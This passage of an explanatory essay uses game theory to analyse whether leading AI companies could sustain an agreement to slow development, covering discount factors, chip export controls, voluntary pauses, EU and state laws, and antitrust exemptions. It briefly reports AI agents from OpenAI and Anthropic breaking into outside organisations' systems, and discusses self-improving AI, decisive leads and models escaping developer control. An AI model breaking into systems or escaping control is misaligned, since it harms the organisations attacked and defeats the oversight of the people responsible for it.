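The calculation may also overstate how quickly a follower would catch up. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a method called distillation, and a follower that relies on it has less to copy when the leaders slow down. It might get close to them but be unable to overtake them. But distillation also keeps the lag short, and Just Security argues that fear of competition law has deterred American companies from jointly resisting distillation.

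### Will there be another round?

AI companies compete again with every release, so a company that breaks a promise can expect its rivals to respond within months. This should make cooperation easier, unless one company could gain a lead too large for others to ever catch up.

Suppose a company values the next round at 0.95 of the present one but thinks each round has a 50% chance of being the last. Its discount factor is $0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.475$, below the 0.5 that the two paint makers needed, so it cheats.

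This belief is more extreme than it sounds. If a round lasts three months, an even chance of the race ending in each round means a 94 per cent chance that it will be over within a year. But if rivals need a year to notice cheating, each round effectively lasts a year, and an even chance of the race ending in that time is enough to undermine an agreement.

Cheating is more tempting if it could produce a decisive lead. Suppose each round has only a 10 per cent chance of being the last, which gives a discount factor of 0.855. Permanent cooperation is then worth 20.7 with the paint makers' payoffs. A company that cheats earns 5 at once, then 5 in every later round if it gains a permanent lead or 1 if it doesn't. Cheating has the higher expected value if the company puts its chance of a permanent lead above 42 per cent.

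The main argument for expecting a decisive lead is that AI could be used to improve AI. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic has also discussed AI that could design its own successor without human help. A company with such a system might improve its AI faster the further ahead it was. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, compared this process to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

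Even then, the lead might not be permanent. Suppose a leader has twice its rival's capability, and each company's growth rate rises in proportion to its capability. The leader initially grows at 10 per cent a month and the rival at 5 per cent. After six months, the leader has 3.5 times the rival's capability. The rival is still ten months behind, although that delay now represents a much larger gap in capability.

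To end the game, the leader would have to use those ten months to stop its rival, for example by disabling its computers or taking away its customers and chips. A large lead doesn't guarantee success. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building one. Sufficiently capable AI might offer easier ways to stop a rival, but nobody has been able to test that. A company that believes a lead would be decisive has a reason to cheat, even if that belief is wrong.

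Share offerings also make companies less patient. Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for dominance before stock market listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. A company that wants to impress investors gains more from getting ahead just before it sells shares. If this raised the payoff for cheating in the paint makers' game from 5 to 7, the required discount factor would rise from 0.5 to 0.67.

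OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, ABC News reported. That delay removes some immediate pressure. Anthropic has already warned investors about "existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. The warning could make a later slowdown easier to defend to shareholders, but it doesn't commit the company to one.

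### Leverage over chips

An agreement among American companies would last longer if the United States could slow foreign developers, and the most obvious way is to limit their access to chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest details. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times.

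On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), affirms the importance of cooperating to enforce each country's rules on sensitive technology and proposes five working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation and one on security. VOA reported that the signatories also promised to act together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology.

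According to TRT Haber's *ABD ve 9 ülke, yapay zekada tedarik zinciri ve altyapı güvenliği için*, neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands signed the declaration, although the Netherlands belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led group behind it. The United States can still put pressure on Taiwan's TSMC and the Dutch company ASML because both depend on American technology and customers. But without the two places that control the hardest steps in chipmaking, the declaration adds less to American power than one might expect from the number of signatures.

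The declaration is also meant to help its members develop AI rather than slow them down. The other working groups include one on adopting AI in important industries and one on policies that promote innovation, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*.

A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade ban by joining the treaty. Chip controls work differently, because a Chinese government that accepted limits on AI would not automatically get more chips. Suppose China values racing with few chips at 6 and holding back with few chips at 4, so it races. If holding back also brought access to chips worth another 3, its value would rise to 7 and China would prefer to hold back.

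Chips would be a riskier reward than sealskins, because China could use them to race. The United States would have to monitor them closely or provide access to them through data centres that it could cut off. Export controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, so US leverage may shrink the longer Washington uses it.

China objected to the declaration. Its foreign ministry opposed exclusive groups in AI, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain. The controls may still lengthen China's lag, which would give American companies more time to slow down if they wanted to. They could also convince Beijing that any American proposal for restraint is meant to keep China behind.

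### Could Washington lead or compel?

The United States could start by restraining its own companies, which are ahead of everyone else's. CNA reports in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* that Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. The government therefore has some power to stop a leading developer.

The United States doesn't currently want a general slowdown. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that President Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world a hoax. CNA reports that he dismissed those calling for a slowdown as "negative forces". Whether a country meets Olson's condition for leadership depends on how much it thinks it would gain. A president who sees no danger sees no benefit in acting to avoid it, however large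 America's share of that benefit might be.

Beijing hasn't offered to slow down either, and its developers would gain ground if American ones did. Washington could try to force Beijing to slow down by tightening chip controls, but it would be hard to justify them as a way to achieve joint restraint while Washington itself rejects restraint. The United States would lead more credibly if its law limited American companies first and allowed the limits to be relaxed if China refused to match them within a fixed time. With a seven-month lead, American developers could slow to four-fifths speed and leave almost three years for negotiations before China caught up.

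### Promises and pauses

Without a binding agreement, companies have made their own promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, according to Semafor, it replaced this pledge with a weaker policy and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A conditional cooperator might behave this way, but in a close race no company has a significant lead, so such a policy may allow all of them to continue.

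Companies did pause for other reasons. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. It also slowed other work and paused its next model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training and outside cyber testing for several weeks after its own models broke into three organisations' systems.

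Their rivals carried on. In August Meta released an open-weight model and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6. Anthropic released a new model on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. In late September OpenAI paused training on its most capable models after another incident and shelved a planned October release. That week Google announced Gemini 4.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its work alone and remain competitive. But they lasted only weeks, and each company was mainly responding to failures in its own systems, which it might do simply to avoid lawsuits or further damage. The other companies had probably planned their releases already, so the releases don't prove that those companies were exploiting the pauses. However, none of them publicly matched OpenAI's pause, and OpenAI didn't make it conditional on their doing so.

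On 29 September all five leading developers and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety, but the accord sets no limit on the pace of development. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke it would risk its reputation and perhaps the president's favour, so $L$ in the deterrence condition is uncertain.

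### Laws with penalties

Europe and two American states have gone further.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty | Limits the pace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Five developers and Nvidia | None in law | No |
| California's frontier AI law | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
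| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers that supply models in the EU | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |

Since the start of 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August. In July the EU postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 or later.

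Suppose a company with a turnover of $30 billion would gain $200 million by hiding a serious incident. The largest European fine would be $900 million, enough to deter the company if the chance of detection were above 22 per cent. A Californian penalty of $1 million would not deter it even if detection were certain, though lawsuits and lost customers might.

The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market. Few large AI companies would willingly give up Europe, so this power resembles the leverage that New York and London had over foreign banks. But it is much less useful against a model that a company uses only internally, and European officials might hesitate to confront Washington after the dispute over the minimum tax.

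None of these laws would penalise a company for developing AI too quickly. They could still support a pacing agreement by penalising false reports, and they would bind newcomers that never joined the agreement.

The state laws may not last. Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from regulating AI, but had to drop the ban from the annual defence bill in December 2025, according to PYMNTS's *State AI Moratorium Dropped From Defense Authorization Bill* (2025). By mid-October 2026 Congress had passed no federal AI law, CNA reported.

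### When slowing down together looks like a cartel

Any company can slow down on its own, but American competition law becomes an obstacle when rivals agree to slow down together. A pacing agreement could look like a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, as Holland & Knight explains. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of others under the "rule of reason". Lawfare proposed that officials publicly commit to applying the rule of reason to good-faith safety research.

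A joint slowdown might be illegal even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' association defended its ban on members bidding against one another on price by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. One expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this ruling might prevent officials from weighing safety against lost competition.

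On 18 September, AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. They based the claim on Amodei's call for coordinated pacing and other executives' public support for it. The subscribers acknowledge that AI may be dangerous, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). They will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public endorsements by several executives may not be enough. Still, the threat of such a suit could deter companies from agreeing to slow development.

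For AI companies, sharing information about a dangerous flaw is legally safer than agreeing on how fast to develop AI. In 2014 American officials said that companies could usually share technical warnings about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests using that statement as a model for sharing AI incidents and defences, but notes that the statement doesn't settle whether companies may discuss release dates or the pace of development.

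### Permission to agree

Before the debate over pacing began, Anthropic had asked regulators to clarify what safety cooperation was legal, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing companies discuss joint limits. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

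The most detailed proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks introduced in July. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI in order to reduce listed dangers. These include biological weapons, large cyberattacks, AI that escapes oversight, and AI that improves itself in ways likely to cause such harms.

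Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before they started, but would not need its approval, and the public would not see their notices. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that almost nothing in the agreement served another purpose. The government could ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the overall danger.

An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), covered sharing information to coordinate a delay, but didn't explicitly protect an agreement to delay. It also required companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier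 in the year, before further negotiations. Google endorsed the Schiff–Banks bill in a statement published by the Office of Senator Banks (2026).

Current and former antitrust officials have been sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that established companies could use them to keep out competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for safety cooperation and offered to meet companies with specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, also saw no need for an exemption.

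Most of the experts the Chamber consulted opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. The Justice Department already lets companies ask whether it intends to challenge a plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department relaunched this programme in July 2026, then withdrew a letter it had issued in 1987. Such reviews often take months, according to Just Security. A favourable letter also wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, so it could not have prevented the subscribers' suit.

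The debate had produced no general exemption by mid-November. The AI guidance the Justice Department announced in December covers how prosecutors judge companies' internal controls, not agreements between rivals, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company didn't need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. OpenAI can pause on its own and share many kinds of information without one, but a binding joint limit would still be legally risky.

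An exemption would remove this risk, but it wouldn't make anyone keep the agreement. The Schiff–Banks bill has no penalty for a company that promises to slow down and then races, and it doesn't bind companies that never join. The exemption that cigarette companies requested in 1969 would have left the same gaps. Congress instead closed them by banning the advertisements. A law that set the limit directly would also mean that AI companies didn't have to agree on it among themselves.

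### Would regulation protect the leaders?

Critics doubt that the companies want restraint for its own sake. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic's safety proposals to a drug company designing approval rules that its generic competitors can't afford to meet. It particularly objects to restrictions on open models.

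As in the earlier cigarette example, a rule that costs every company the same amount would burden small companies most. Lawmakers can reduce this burden by exempting them. California, for instance, applies its more demanding rules only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue-based exemption would be less suitable if a small company could build an equally dangerous model.

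Anthropic's draft bill doesn't clearly fit the charge. It would require tests and independent evaluations of frontier models. It would also let a federal judge stop a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Anthropic would have to meet these requirements too.

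But the draft would also override some state laws and prevent any department other than Commerce from seeking to stop a model. Anthropic had an obvious reason to want such limits, since the government had suspended its models in June. The draft would let evaluators take payment from the companies they assessed, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act.

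Critics therefore disagree about whether the rules Anthropic wants are too strict or too weak. Both sides could be partly right, because a rule can be expensive enough to discourage newcomers but still do little to restrain the leading companies.

The kind of limit a leading AI company accepts would be better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation. Suppose the leader has a capability of 100 and its nearest rival has 90. If a law lets each gain no more than 5 a month, the leader can keep its lead of 10. If the law instead sets a ceiling of 110 until safety research catches up, the rival can draw level. A leader that accepted the ceiling would be letting its rival catch up, which a company trying to protect its position would want to avoid.
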